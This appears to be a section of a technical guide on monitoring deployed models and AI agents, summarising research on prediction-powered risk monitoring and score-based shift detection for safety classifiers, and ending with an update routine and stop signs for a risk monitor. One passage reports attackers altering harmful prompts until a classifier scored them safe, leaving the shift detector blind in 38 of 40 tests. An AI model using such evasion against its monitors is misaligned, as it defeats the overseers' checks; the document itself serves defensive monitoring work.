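A team that has updated its risk model needs to know if it later gets worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few checked outcomes with many automatic guesses. Their estimate of a model's average error is

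average guessed error on unchecked cases + (average true error − average guessed error on checked cases).

The same correction works for a rate of harm. Suppose an automatic test finds corruption in 3% of 1,000 detours. Engineers inspect another 100 detours chosen at random and find six corrupted databases, while the test finds four in the same 100. The corrected estimate is 3% + (6% − 4%) = 5%.

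The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. It guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however poor the automatic guesses are. But it needs at least one true label at every step and does not guarantee a fast alarm.

In one test, an image classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only true labels. An earlier method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error passed the permitted level at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the method that used only true labels. Each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. Automatic guesses for the unlabelled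 cases shortened a delay of around 200 steps by 30 to 40.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period. If a monitor's error is 1% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 5%, the average error takes another 333 steps to pass 2%, even if the team knows every outcome.

The checked cases must also be a random sample of the cases the team wants to know about. If the monitor blocks every direct migration, the team never gets a true label for that route. The correction can then work only for allowed actions, unless the team also lets some blocked ones through.

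Some methods need no labels because they watch the model's scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

The detector raised an alarm in all 800 tests, which covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of the tests, it raised an alarm only after the change began and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The changes were drastic, though, since most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The tests measured whether the scores changed, not whether the classifier became less accurate.

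Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation where only some of the inputs changed, the detector caught the change 80% of the time only if at least 20% of the inputs had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of inputs, but took about 930 steps.

Leong also found that when attackers altered harmful prompts until one classifier scored them as safe, the detector for that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 tests, because the scores looked normal. The detector would likewise miss unfamiliar states if a risk model gave them ordinary low scores. False alarms in Leong's tests rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from several sources instead of one. A migration team should therefore take its reference scores from runs with the monitor on.

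After an alarm, Leong tried to recalibrate the classifiers without new labels by giving more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones. Each prediction could include more than one label, and the aim was for it to contain the correct label 90% of the time. The reweighting had almost no effect on three of the four classifiers. The method could tell old and new cases apart perfectly, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight. These equal weights put the effective sample size close to its maximum, which would normally be a good sign.

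For one kind of change, describing each case with 32 numbers instead of thousands raised the share of correct predictions from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The recalibration isn't guaranteed to work, so a team still needs some true labels to check it.

### An update routine and when to stop it

An update can follow these steps:

1. Save the current model, its thresholds and the complete log, so that the team can return to them.
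2. Divide the new records into actions the monitor allowed normally, actions it released at random and actions it blocked or changed.
3. Estimate the risk of each action from the runs that carried it out, and the risk after an intervention from the runs that received one.
4. List every state where the monitor's decision would change, and look at the evidence for each.
5. Run the new model silently alongside the old one, then let it control a random share of runs and compare the harms.
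6. Recalibrate the detectors of unfamiliar states on runs with the new monitor.

The trial in step 5 has to be large enough to reveal a bad update. The team needs about 380 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an overall risk of 1.2% from one of 4.6%. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more runs.

Any of the signs in this table should stop the update:

| Sign | Likely problem |
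|---|---|
| The estimate for a blocked action falls, but no new run carried it out | The model has mistaken the effect of the block for safety |
| An estimate goes up and down with each new version | Retraining is alternating between two values |
| Harm rises in the trial, even if AUC or calibration improves | The new interventions are harmful, or the model allows too much |
| Five of ten released actions end in harm, when the estimate is 20% | The action has probably become more dangerous, since chance alone would do this about 3% of the time |
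| Reweighting gives nearly all old records the same minimum weight | The old records are too different from the new ones to recalibrate the model |
| The team has replaced the agent's model or changed the wording of refusals | The records describe a different agent or a different intervention |

When one of these signs appears, the team should go back to the last version that passed a trial. If released actions are causing the harm, it should also stop releasing them. If the agent has changed, even the old monitor has not passed a trial with it, so until the team has new records, it should run the new agent in a simulation or on copies of real databases.
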